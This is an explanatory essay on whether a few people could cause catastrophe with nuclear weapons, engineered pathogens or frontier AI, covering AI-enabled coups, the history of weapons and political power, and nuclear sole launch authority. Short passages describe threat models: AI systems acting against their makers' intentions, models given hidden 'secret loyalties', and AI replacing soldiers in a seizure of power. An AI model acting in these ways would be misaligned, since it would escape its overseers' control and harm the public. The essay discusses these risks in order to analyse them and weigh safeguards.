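# Destructive Capability in Few Hands: Whether a Small Group Could Impose Catastrophe on Everyone Else

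## What it means for a few people to endanger everyone

Some technologies let the people who control them kill, disable or subdue others on a very large scale. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example, and engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are newer candidates. Much of the debate about these technologies concerns who should control them, and how many people should. The question here is whether a very small group, from one person to a few dozen, could use them to cause a catastrophe for people who never agreed to the risk.

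A dam above a populated valley can illustrate most of the terms used here. Anyone who opened all the gates at once could drown the towns below, so control of the gates is a *destructive capability*. The capability has to be practical, so a visitor who has memorised the drawings but can't get into the control room doesn't have it. The gates are *dual-use* because the same machinery waters the fields. A *holder* is a person or organisation able to decide alone to use the capability. The chief engineer is a holder if nobody has to countersign, much as the president of the United States is for a nuclear launch. *Concentration* describes the situation where the engineer has the only keys, and *diffusion* the one where the water company cuts a set for every farmer along the river. A *check on power* is anything that lets others refuse, block, expose or reverse what a holder does, such as a night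 guard who could refuse to unlock the door.

A small group can have many people working for it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's introduction to the subject for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Hardly any of them had a say in whether to bomb a city. The relevant count is therefore the people who decide, plus any others who could have stopped them.

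"Catastrophe" also needs a definition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain any influence over civilisation's direction. A plague that killed a hundred million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be none of these. That bar is too high for the present question, so catastrophe here also includes deaths in the millions, a threshold set by convention, and a population's loss of every realistic means of removing its rulers, including revolt and waiting for the dictator to die. Evidence that a few people could do terrible damage still falls well short of showing that they could end humanity. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the initial failure, its spread, the failure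 of the barriers and the failure of recovery each need their own argument.

### Killing, ruling and gambling

A few people might set out to kill, or to take control and keep it, or they might take a risk for some ordinary reason and cause a catastrophe they didn't intend. The difference matters because a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

Deliberate mass killing requires both motive and ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the two rarely coincide. A person able to release a plague, he observes, probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. Disturbed loners who want to kill a crowd mostly can't build the weapon. He fears that AI will give them the biologist's ability by guiding them through the work for weeks or months, the way technical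 support guides a customer through a repair.

Amodei says the best objection is that being able to carry out an attack doesn't make someone want to. A contagious agent may well infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at chosen victims, and months of careful laboratory work require patience that most would-be killers lack. Amodei thinks this is flimsy protection, because organised terrorists do plan patiently and the motive has to appear only once. The dispute depends on how would-be killers would behave if they had the necessary skill, and their past behaviour is weak evidence of that because lack of skill was what held them back.

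The remedies against killing work mainly by denying people the ability to kill. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and can add classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous answers. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, but they often don't. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Vaccines and air purification would limit the damage if an attack happened anyway.

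A plague is of little use to someone who wants to rule, because he needs living people to obey him. Historically, that meant winning over a large number of people, and *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions that soldiers who refuse orders and officials who stall could get in the way. AI might do the work of both. An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. Amodei worries more about seizures of power than about terrorism, and expects them from larger and better-established actors. DNA screening would not slow down a general, but a rule that several people in different institutions must agree before a drone army moves might. Amodei says his main fear about such weapons is too few "fingers on the button". Vetting does little against a would-be ruler,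 since he may already have lawful access.

An *imposed gamble* is a risk of catastrophe that a few people accept on behalf of everyone, without intending harm. Their motives are respectable, such as profit, discovery, or the fear that somebody worse will get there first. One example is mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, and scientists might one day build bacteria with the opposite handedness, partly because mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting medicines. Amodei relays a 2024 warning from prominent scientists that existing organisms might be unable to digest such bacteria, which could then spread without limit and, at worst, destroy all life on Earth. A laboratory that built them to make medicines would be risking everyone else's life on its own understanding of the biology.

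AI development may be another such wager. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that badly specified objectives, careless organisations or competitive haste could lead AI to cause a catastrophe even if neither the AI nor its owners are hostile. Amodei himself calls it a real risk, "with a measurable probability of happening", that AI systems will act against their makers' intentions. He also thinks the odds of coming through are good, and his company continues to build AI. He may be right about the odds, but most of the people who would bear the loss have no part in the decision. Locks and background checks don't help, because the people taking the risk are authorised to do the work. The remedy has to be someone outside the project who can examine the risk beforehand and refuse permission.

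### Makers, rulers and outsiders

The small groups come in three kinds. Makers are the scientists and company leaders who create a capability. Rulers are heads of state and military commanders, who have institutions ready to use it. Outsiders steal, buy or download it, or trick someone into handing it over.

AI companies understand their systems best and have them first, but they command no army. This is roughly why Amodei ranks them fourth among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI industries, and undemocratic countries with large datacentres, in that order. Companies, he says, lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He admits that the subject is awkward for him as the chief executive of an AI company, and readers may want to discount the ranking a little, though his reason is fair. *AI-enabled coups*,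 a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup. Neither list includes terrorists or loners, who are dangerous mainly because they might kill people, not because they could keep control of a country.

These categories can overlap. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been responsible for the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, was a biodefence researcher, an insider who did what people expect of a terrorist. A government that seized a foreign company's datacentre on its own soil would be both a ruler and an outsider. So vetting users keeps strangers out but doesn't settle who monitors the people who pass.

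### Frontier models and their first users

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label when enough others overtake it. A model usually consists of an enormous set of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. To train it, developers start with arbitrary values and have computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and then until it does useful tasks well. Training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and data, and engineers who are in short supply. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training Grok-4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, cost $480 million, more than any earlier model.

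Few organisations can pay for that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counted five companies that control the models most other AI products depend on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, finds that concentration increases further up the chain, from the models to their inputs. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

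Once a model is trained, its weights are a file, and running one copy takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it. Running very many copies at the same time still requires a datacentre. A government that has a datacentre and obtains the file could therefore use a frontier model at large scale, even if it could not build the next one.

The developer has a head start because, on the day training finishes, it has the only copy of the weights and the machines to run many copies at once. Amodei expects that the computers used to train what he calls "powerful AI", a system better than Nobel Prize winners across most fields, could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. That is a projection about future systems, but today's developers can also test a model, use it for their own research or set it to work on anything else before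 any customer has seen it.

The developer then decides who can use the model, unless a law or a government intervenes. It may keep the model for itself (an *internal-only model*) or give the model, or its full abilities, only to users it has chosen or vetted (*restricted release*). It may sell access to the public while keeping the weights on its own computers. Or it may publish the weights, which makes an *open-weight model* that anyone can download and run. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they haven't released, and expects access to narrow as capabilities grow more dangerous. Publishing the weights doesn't make everyone equally capable because, as the LessWrong essay points out, running AI at scale still depends on the same few suppliers of chips and computing power.

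### Definitions of extreme power concentration

A few people already hold a lot of power, so writers who worry about something worse have had to explain what would be different. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even against resistance. As a baseline, 80,000 Hours observes that no country now earns much more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

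Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* defines such concentration as the possibility that AI lets a small group gain "durable control over the lives of everyone else". 80,000 Hours describes a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, a coup in one country, even a powerful one, would be only a step towards that world, because no single government today makes all those decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the most extreme case, in which a single country, company or person holds almost all global power. A dominant country of several hundred million people, however, is a small group only if a small group runs it.

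Stead and Hobbs give the most detailed definition, which has three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a few to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The second condition excludes a company that could subdue a country tomorrow but has so far chosen not to. That is reasonable for classifying outcomes but awkward for preventing them, since once all three conditions hold, it is by definition too late to act. Concentration in the plain sense, meaning that few hold the power, begins earlier, when the holders may still be behaving well.

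Other writers use similar words for something much milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its example is three large AI corporations that collect large amounts of data and sell it to a government for surveillance. Rising inequality would also count, so an expert who rates this risk as likely is not necessarily predicting that a few people will rule the world.

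### The tension between the two dangers

80,000 Hours concedes that the risk of somebody using the most dangerous capabilities for a biological massacre would be much lower if only one actor had access to them. But according to Longview Philanthropy, exclusive access is also one way a small group could come to dominate everyone else. Giving more actors access makes domination harder, because each then has rivals who can resist. It also adds people who might want to kill, and one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon is enough to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry as the vulnerable world hypothesis.

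Gambles are a danger whether several developers compete or only one exists. Competing developers have a reason to skimp on safety that a sole developer would lack. But a sole developer has no competitor to notice its mistakes, and if no one else understands the technology, outsiders will struggle to check its claims. 80,000 Hours adds that the prospect of one winner could make powerful actors more willing to make risky bets, for fear of losing out.

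The number of groups that hold advanced AI also depends on whether one counts across the world or within a single country. Amodei imagines several great powers, each with its own advanced AI and none able to defeat the others. The world would then have several holders, but each country might have just one, with nobody else there who has comparable AI to oppose it. Oversight can shift the problem in a similar way. 80,000 Hours warns that more government control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so.

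Some measures can reduce both dangers. Better security at AI companies slows diffusion, which by itself favours the few who already have access. But it also makes it harder for an insider to give a model a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. 80,000 Hours expects the second effect to outweigh the first. That seems plausible if the security rules bind the company's leaders, but much less plausible if those leaders can waive them.

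## How the cost of weapons affects who rules

The idea that technology shifts power towards the people who control it is much older than AI. In 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a hopeful lecture about what science would do for human happiness. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in a short book, *Icarus* (1924), that science would mostly strengthen the groups already in charge.

Russell's main example was a government's control over distant provinces. He observed that provincial governors in ancient empires decided almost everything themselves, and a sovereign who disliked the results could do little short of fighting a civil war. The telegraph let the government send orders at once, and the railway let it send troops if anyone disobeyed. Mass-circulation newspapers and state schools also made opinion more uniform. Russell expected that over the next fifty years or so governments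 would increasingly suit "the men who control armaments and raw materials", even where elections continued. He saw only one solid hope, that one group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world by force and grow milder once it felt secure, though he added that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, made a more general claim in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943. He argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is a power that some people have and may or may not let others share. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. An airline can refuse to carry someone, and an air force can bomb them. With contraception, the living can prevent future generations or selectively breed them. Lewis thought some people would hold this kind of power over others even if better morals kept anyone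 from misusing science, and that public ownership would only hand the power to a government. If planners ever learned to design their descendants, he thought, the result would be "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

Lewis seems right that these powers are also powers over people. But that is true of very many tools, and it leaves open whether a few hundred people or a few hundred million will hold these powers. Lewis arrives at his "few hundreds" by also assuming that one generation will gain the ability to shape all later ones and that a small minority will do the shaping. Explaining why some weapons end up in few hands and others in many requires a further argument.

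### Orwell's rule

George Orwell thought the answer was mainly cost. He set out his view in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article for the weekly *Tribune* in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In each age some weapon dominates warfare, and people who have it can usually defeat people who don't.
2. If that weapon is expensive or difficult to make, only a powerful state can have it in quantity.
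3. Such a state can crush both weaker countries and its own rebels, so despotism becomes more likely.
4. If the weapon is cheap and simple, ordinary people can arm themselves, and their rulers have to take a revolt seriously.

Orwell classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because people could make it almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it easily, so even Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for their independence. In his view, every development after that favoured the state. Five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945.

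Under Orwell's rule, a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A thousand rebels with rifles are a serious problem for a government that has only riflemen, but a smaller one for a government with armoured cars. So even in Orwell's account, whom a weapon favours depends on both its price and how the other side can respond.

Because the atomic bomb was extremely expensive, Orwell expected two or three giant states to acquire it, refrain from using it on each other, and threaten people who couldn't retaliate. He wrote that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state or plunged everyone back into barbarism. As he expected, the nuclear powers have not used the bomb on each other. But he also thought the outlook for subject peoples would become more hopeless, and over the next thirty years most British and French colonies became independent,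 although both countries had acquired nuclear weapons.

### How many people a ruler needs

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski paid more attention to the number of people a state needs for war. His *military participation ratio* is the share of the population that a state uses for military purposes. A kingdom of a million people has a ratio of 0.5% if it relies on 5,000 knights, and 10% if it relies on a militia of 100,000 farmers. Andreski argued that a higher ratio tends to make a society more equal, because rulers who need many people to fight must keep them willing. In a passage reprinted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog post about the book, he wrote that military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing "naked power", the ability to use violence.

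Andreski would not have trusted Russell's remedy. He thought better transport and the growing superiority of armies over unarmed people had made it fairly easy to rule the whole world by force, and he doubted that even the United States would stay liberal if it did.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces the idea of a link between fighting and political rights to *The Constitution of the Athenians*, an anonymous pamphlet probably from the fifth century BC. Its author disliked democracy but conceded that the poor of Athens had some claim to their influence, since they rowed the warships. Andreski's theory fits these ships better than Orwell's does. They were expensive and complex for their time, so Orwell's rule would seem to group them with battleships, but each needed about 170 rowers, many of them citizens with a vote.

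Military service doesn't automatically bring rights, however. Yagil Levy, a political sociologist, uses the term *convertibility* for a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rights and other rewards. He treats the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect convertibility. After the First World War, for example, southern states still kept most Black veterans from voting.

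Carroll Quigley, a historian at Georgetown University, combined the weapon and the user. He distinguished amateur weapons, which are cheap and easy to use, from specialised ones, and thought the amateur kind could encourage democracy, according to a review of his posthumous *Weapons Systems and Political Stability* that the blog Subrealism (2017) reposted. Another blog, Isegoria, reproduces a summary table from Harry Hogan's foreword to the book, which runs roughly as follows:

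| Form of government | Main weapons and forces | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Feudalism | Mounted knights and castles | 970 to 1200 |
| Feudal monarchy | Hired men-at-arms and archers | 1200 to 1520 |
| Dynastic monarchy | Hired soldiers with muskets, pikes and cannon | 1520 to 1800 |
| Democracy | Mass armies of citizens | 1800 to 1935 |
| Managerial bureaucracy | Specialist armies | 1935 onwards |

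The table places muskets under dynastic monarchy, whereas Orwell considered the musket a weapon of democracy. Around 1800, the table mainly shows a change in who carries the gun, which supports Andreski. The later rows need some caution because Quigley died before he finished the book. *Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms* (Sachdeva, 2023) notes that the book's history stops at about 1500.

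### Railways and the mass army

Onorato and colleagues have much better evidence on when armies became large. They compiled figures on army size, and on the share of the population under arms, for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They then analysed the 443 cases where they had figures for a power in a year when it was at war. They compared each country with itself over time, looking for jumps at 1789, 1859 and 1970. They chose 1789 because many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the citizen army, 1859 because France first made significant use of railways in a war that year, and 1970 because cruise missiles became practical around then.

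The data show no jump in army size after 1789. After 1859, wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share had averaged only 1.6% in the eighteenth century. After 1970 it fell back to roughly its level before the railways.

The researchers argue that railways made mass armies possible by supplying them with food. Earlier armies had mostly lived off the surrounding land, so Napoleon's troops had to keep moving or starve, and an army of millions would have starved very quickly. Much later, guided missiles and bombs allowed states to deliver explosives from far away with fewer people. When the researchers added railway length and the possession of cruise missiles to their equations, longer railways were associated with more mobilisation and cruise missiles with less, and the jumps at 1859 and 1970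 were no longer statistically significant.

The railway result is fairly convincing. Separate evidence suggests that, with a few exceptions, governments preparing for war took control of railways without building more of them, which makes it less likely that war preparation explains the result. The study has no comparable evidence about missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970. There is also some disagreement about the French Revolution. Eloranta and Hoffman say in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of the economic history of war, that the revolutionary and Napoleonic conflicts changed the nature of warfare. Those conflicts may have done so without making armies much larger across the great powers.

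Railways are a problem for Orwell's rule because they are among the most expensive and centralised technologies, yet they made states depend on millions of ordinary people. Russell also used the railway as his example of how a capital could send troops against the disobedient. Onorato and colleagues don't test whether larger armies led to democracy, although they mention that a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage in the context of the First World War. If Andreski was right about the bargaining power of soldiers, ordinary people have lost some of that power since 1970, and AI that replaced soldiers could reduce it further.

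### Cases that test the rule

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup led to feudalism. Stirrups allowed a rider to brace himself and strike with a lance backed by the full weight of a charging horse, but horses, armour and years of training were expensive. In White's account, the eighth-century Frankish ruler Charles Martel therefore seized church land and gave it to warriors in return for service on horseback, and feudalism grew from this exchange. White's argument resembles Orwell's in linking an expensive way of fighting to the power of a small group over everyone else.

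Other historians soon disputed almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected in 1963 that White had drawn large conclusions from thin evidence. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that cavalry charges weren't decisive in Martel's wars, that archaeologists had found few stirrups in graves of the period, and that Martel had ordinary political reasons for handing out land. The Anglo-Saxons also knew of the stirrup but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. White himself had compared a new device to an open door that nobody is compelled to enter. The critics seem to have the better case on Martel, and if they are right, the stirrup was at most one of several things that helped mounted warriors become powerful.

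Cheap weapons have also been useful to tyrants. Onorato and colleagues' table of recruitment shows Prussia and Russia conscripting soldiers for much of the eighteenth century, when neither was democratic. Russia made conscription universal in 1874, under a tsar. Officers decided where a peasant pointed his musket, and he faced severe punishment if he ran away, so carrying one did not give him the power that Orwell's rule might suggest. Rebels need some organisation of their own before cheap guns are much use to them, and autocrats work hard to stop them from organising.

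Democracies have built some of the most expensive weapons in history. Britain was building huge battleships before the First World War and gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918. The United States developed the atomic bomb in secret, at enormous cost, and went on holding elections. Democracy may have survived these weapons partly because they are poor tools for governing. A battleship can't patrol a street, and a ruler who dropped an atomic bomb on his own capital would destroy much of what he ruled. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1989, but they didn't save the communist governments of Eastern Europe once Soviet leaders declined to send in troops. Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favor despotism works better for tanks, which can control streets.

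The side with the more expensive weapons does not always win. Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, argued that the aim in war is to break the other side's organisation so that it can no longer resist. Bombing could do this to an industrial society. In Vietnam, he thought, American forces killed a great many people without disrupting the scattered organisation of the Viet Cong, which they had failed to recognise as an organisation. In a 1961 passage reprinted by the Independent Institute (1983), he hoped weapons would become so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas would make weapons of mass destruction futile and democracy would revive. This hope is attractive if the guerrillas are democrats, but if such weapons could also kill crowds, they would be just as available to someone who wanted only to do that.

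### Technologies that require central control

The political theorist Langdon Winner asked in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) whether a technology ever makes a particular kind of authority unavoidable. He distinguished two claims that people often confuse. The stronger claim is that the technology cannot work without certain social arrangements, such as a hierarchy. The weaker claim is that it fits well with those arrangements but could work under others.

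Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement was the atomic bomb, which is so lethal that whoever has one must keep it under a strict chain of command. Solar power illustrates the weaker claim, that a technology can suit an arrangement without requiring it. Its advocates said that it suited decentralised, democratic communities, and perhaps it does, but a large company could still own all the panels. The musket is similar, since both the rebels of Massachusetts in 1775 and the kings of Prussia could use it.

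Railways are harder to classify. Friedrich Engels, whom Winner discusses, argued that railways, cotton mills and ships at sea can't run without somebody in authority. That is plausible, since trains would collide if every driver chose his own timetable. But running the trains doesn't amount to ruling the country, and Winner was careful about inferring one from the other. Even with the bomb, he allowed that a democracy might stop the habits of command from spreading to the rest of society.

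Nuclear weapons require tight custody, but that doesn't determine who gives the orders or how many people must agree before anyone uses them. Requiring two signatures would keep strangers out just as well as requiring one. When somebody claims that a technology is too dangerous for anything but central control, the danger may justify only some of that control, and the rest may merely suit the people in charge.

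### What matters besides price

Cost still matters, because rebels can't build a weapon that requires the industry of a great power. But a low price puts a weapon in many hands only if people can learn to use it. The longbow was cheap, and Orwell called it democratic, but it took years of practice to use well. English kings ordered their subjects to practise and used the trained archers to invade France. A musketeer could learn the basics in weeks. Amodei fears that AI could remove a similar barrier by talking an unskilled person through making a biological weapon, even if the price of the equipment stayed the same.

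Secrecy can keep even an affordable weapon scarce. The Byzantine Empire burned enemy ships with Greek fire, an incendiary liquid probably based on petroleum, and guarded the method so well that historians still aren't sure what it was. The United States couldn't keep the atomic bomb secret for nearly as long. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies helped, and so did the public knowledge that such a bomb would work, which is often a large part of a weapon's secret.

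Supply and countermeasures can change who benefits from a weapon that is already widespread, as happened in Ethiopia. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles from European dealers and governments, including Italy's, and his army beat the Italians at Adwa in 1896, which fits Orwell's rule almost perfectly. Rifles were still cheap in 1935, but when Italy prepared to invade again, Britain and France halted arms sales to both sides. This hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons. The Italians also brought aircraft and mustard gas, against which most Ethiopian soldiers had no defence, and they took the capital within eight months of invading.

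## Nuclear weapons and the authority of one person

Nuclear weapons already allow a very small group to bring catastrophe on everyone else. Nine countries have them, and in practically every one a single leader decides whether to use them, as the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. Orwell's rule about expensive weapons helps explain why so few countries have the bomb, but not why one person usually decides whether to use it.

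### How an American president orders a launch

The United States designed its launch procedure mainly for a surprise attack, with enemy missiles already in the air. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what would happen. Satellites would detect the heat of the launch almost at once, and radars could pick up the missiles about ten minutes later. Officers would judge whether the warning was real, call in more senior people and then contact the president. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, might also advise, if anyone could reach them. The president would have less than ten minutes to decide and could ignore all of their advice.

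A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, known as the football, that holds a short menu of prepared strikes. The president also has a card of codes, known as the biscuit, which lets an officer at the Pentagon's command centre confirm that the caller is the president. The centre then sends the crews a short message with the chosen plan and the separate codes that unlock the missiles. Land-based missiles could take off about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and none can be called back once launched.

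No one in this sequence can veto the president's order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president can consult military advisers, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of the nuclear-armed states, found that officials and experts contradict one another on whether the order passes through the defence secretary, but concluded that the secretary couldn't block it in any case.

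Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. The law of armed conflict requires a strike to be necessary, to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called on a quiet morning and asked for a nuclear strike, he would first want to know why anyone was discussing nuclear weapons at all. The duty to refuse offers some protection against sudden madness, but much less during a war, when a president can make a plausible legal case for many more strikes. Missile crews can't provide this check, because they know almost nothing about why the order was given and have to presume that it is lawful.

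### Why nobody else has to agree

President Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that "History had given him this power," according to a record of the conversation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it. The directive also told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman took control only in August 1945, after the bombing had begun, and in 1948 the policy paper NSC-30 confirmed that the decision belonged to the president. According to Knight-Boyle, Truman wanted to keep the weapons away from overzealous commanders.

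President Eisenhower loosened this arrangement in the 1950s because he feared that a Soviet attack might cut him off from his forces. He gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they couldn't reach him in time. In 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that one of these commanders could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whichever country was responsible. Later presidents withdrew the permissions, the last apparently in 1992.

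Sole authority was therefore meant to reduce the number of people who could launch nuclear weapons, and it did. But the fear of reckless generals never required that the president decide alone. Eisenhower's commanders were dangerous because each could start a war without anyone else's agreement. Requiring the president to get a second official's agreement would not have recreated that danger, since that official could only have prevented a war.

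### Britain, Russia and China

In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, a defence minister told Parliament in February 2026 (Hansard, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). Two officials, one military and one civilian, help authenticate the order, and pairs of people check it at each later stage. A report on the website of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a rule requiring a senior deputy to join the prime minister in sending the order. Lewis and Tertrais reject a similar claim, that the chief of the defence staff must add his codes, and say former officials vigorously dispute it.

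Every new prime minister also writes a letter to the commander of each of Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines, to guide him if an attack has wiped out the government. Past options included retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces, and using his own judgment. A prime minister who chose the last option would pass the decision to a single unelected officer.

Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff may have a larger role than their American counterparts. The three apparently prepare the authorisation together, and at least the president and the minister have briefcases for sending it. Lewis and Tertrais think a launch may require all three, but they rely heavily on a book from 2003. The other two may also do little to restrain a president who appoints them. Russia also has a last-resort system called Perimetr,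 which lets officers send the launch order themselves if the leadership has switched it on, nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian soil and contact with the leaders is lost.

China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which is formally a committee. In 2019 Xi Jinping was the only civilian among its seven members, and Lewis and Tertrais judged that the decision to use nuclear weapons would probably be his alone. Purges since 2023 have removed most of the generals who served on it with him, so its formal membership is a poor guide to who could resist him. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which was an unusual physical safeguard. Submarines on patrol can't keep them apart, and China has been sending more of its weapons to sea.

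### How many people could die

The largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war come from famine. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues calculated them in a 2022 article in the journal *Nature Food*. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and it would dim the sun for years. The researchers fed six quantities of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather to estimate harvests and fish catches, and worked out how many people each country could keep alive on the remaining food. They assumed that international trade would stop and that people would eat half of the grain now used for animal feed. Three of the six wars give an idea of the range:

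| War | Weapons used | Soot, millions of tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Critics mostly dispute the study's starting assumption about soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the simulated area had far less to burn than a dense Asian city. Other researchers argue that people would adapt, for example by growing hardier crops and keeping some trade going.

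The figure of five billion is best read as the toll if the cities burned fiercely and the survivors coped badly. A war on that scale would also require two leaders to launch their weapons, because no president controls both arsenals, although a nuclear power that is attacked is quite likely to retaliate. Even without famine, each of the three wars would kill at least tens of millions of people, which is easily a catastrophe.

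### What the safeguards stop

Peter Feaver, a political scientist, describes an "always/never" dilemma in which nuclear weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. In the early years a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had custody of American bombs, so the air force had to obtain a bomb from the agency before using it. As the military took over custody, engineers added locks that open only with a code from higher command. The two-person rule, which requires at least two people to act together, protects against a single rogue officer.

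These safeguards work well against theft, accident and mutiny, but they don't protect against the president, because they are designed to allow a launch when the president orders one. Knight-Boyle gives the example of land-based missiles. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch them. One crew acting alone therefore can't start a war, but six of the ten officers could refuse a valid order and the missiles would still launch. The designers wanted to prevent a few frightened or disloyal people from disarming the country, but the same precaution makes it hard for a few conscientious people to stop a terrible order.

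### Arkhipov, Petrov and Schlesinger

People below the top of the chain of command have sometimes mattered too. It is well documented that on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior staff officer also aboard, helped to talk him out of it. In the popular version, three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone voted no. Other veterans of the mission doubted Orlov's story, and Arkhipov's own account places the danger later, when American aircraft fired near the submarine after it had surfaced.

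Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. He correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket launches. It is less certain that he prevented a war. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and if he had called the warning genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, with no confirmation from ground radar. He removed one serious risk at a tense time, but nobody knows how many other people would also have had to make mistakes for a war to start.

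Neither man disobeyed an order from his country's leader. The best-known case involving a leader is from 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and close to resigning. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military officials to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle reports this as fact, but no written instruction has surfaced, and the story depends on press reports and later recollections. The evidence is firmer for General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who told Congress in 2021 that at the end of President Trump's first term he had asked officers in the nuclear chain to call him if an order came. Subordinates had no duty to obey Schlesinger or Milley over the president, so both arrangements relied on people being willing to break the rules.

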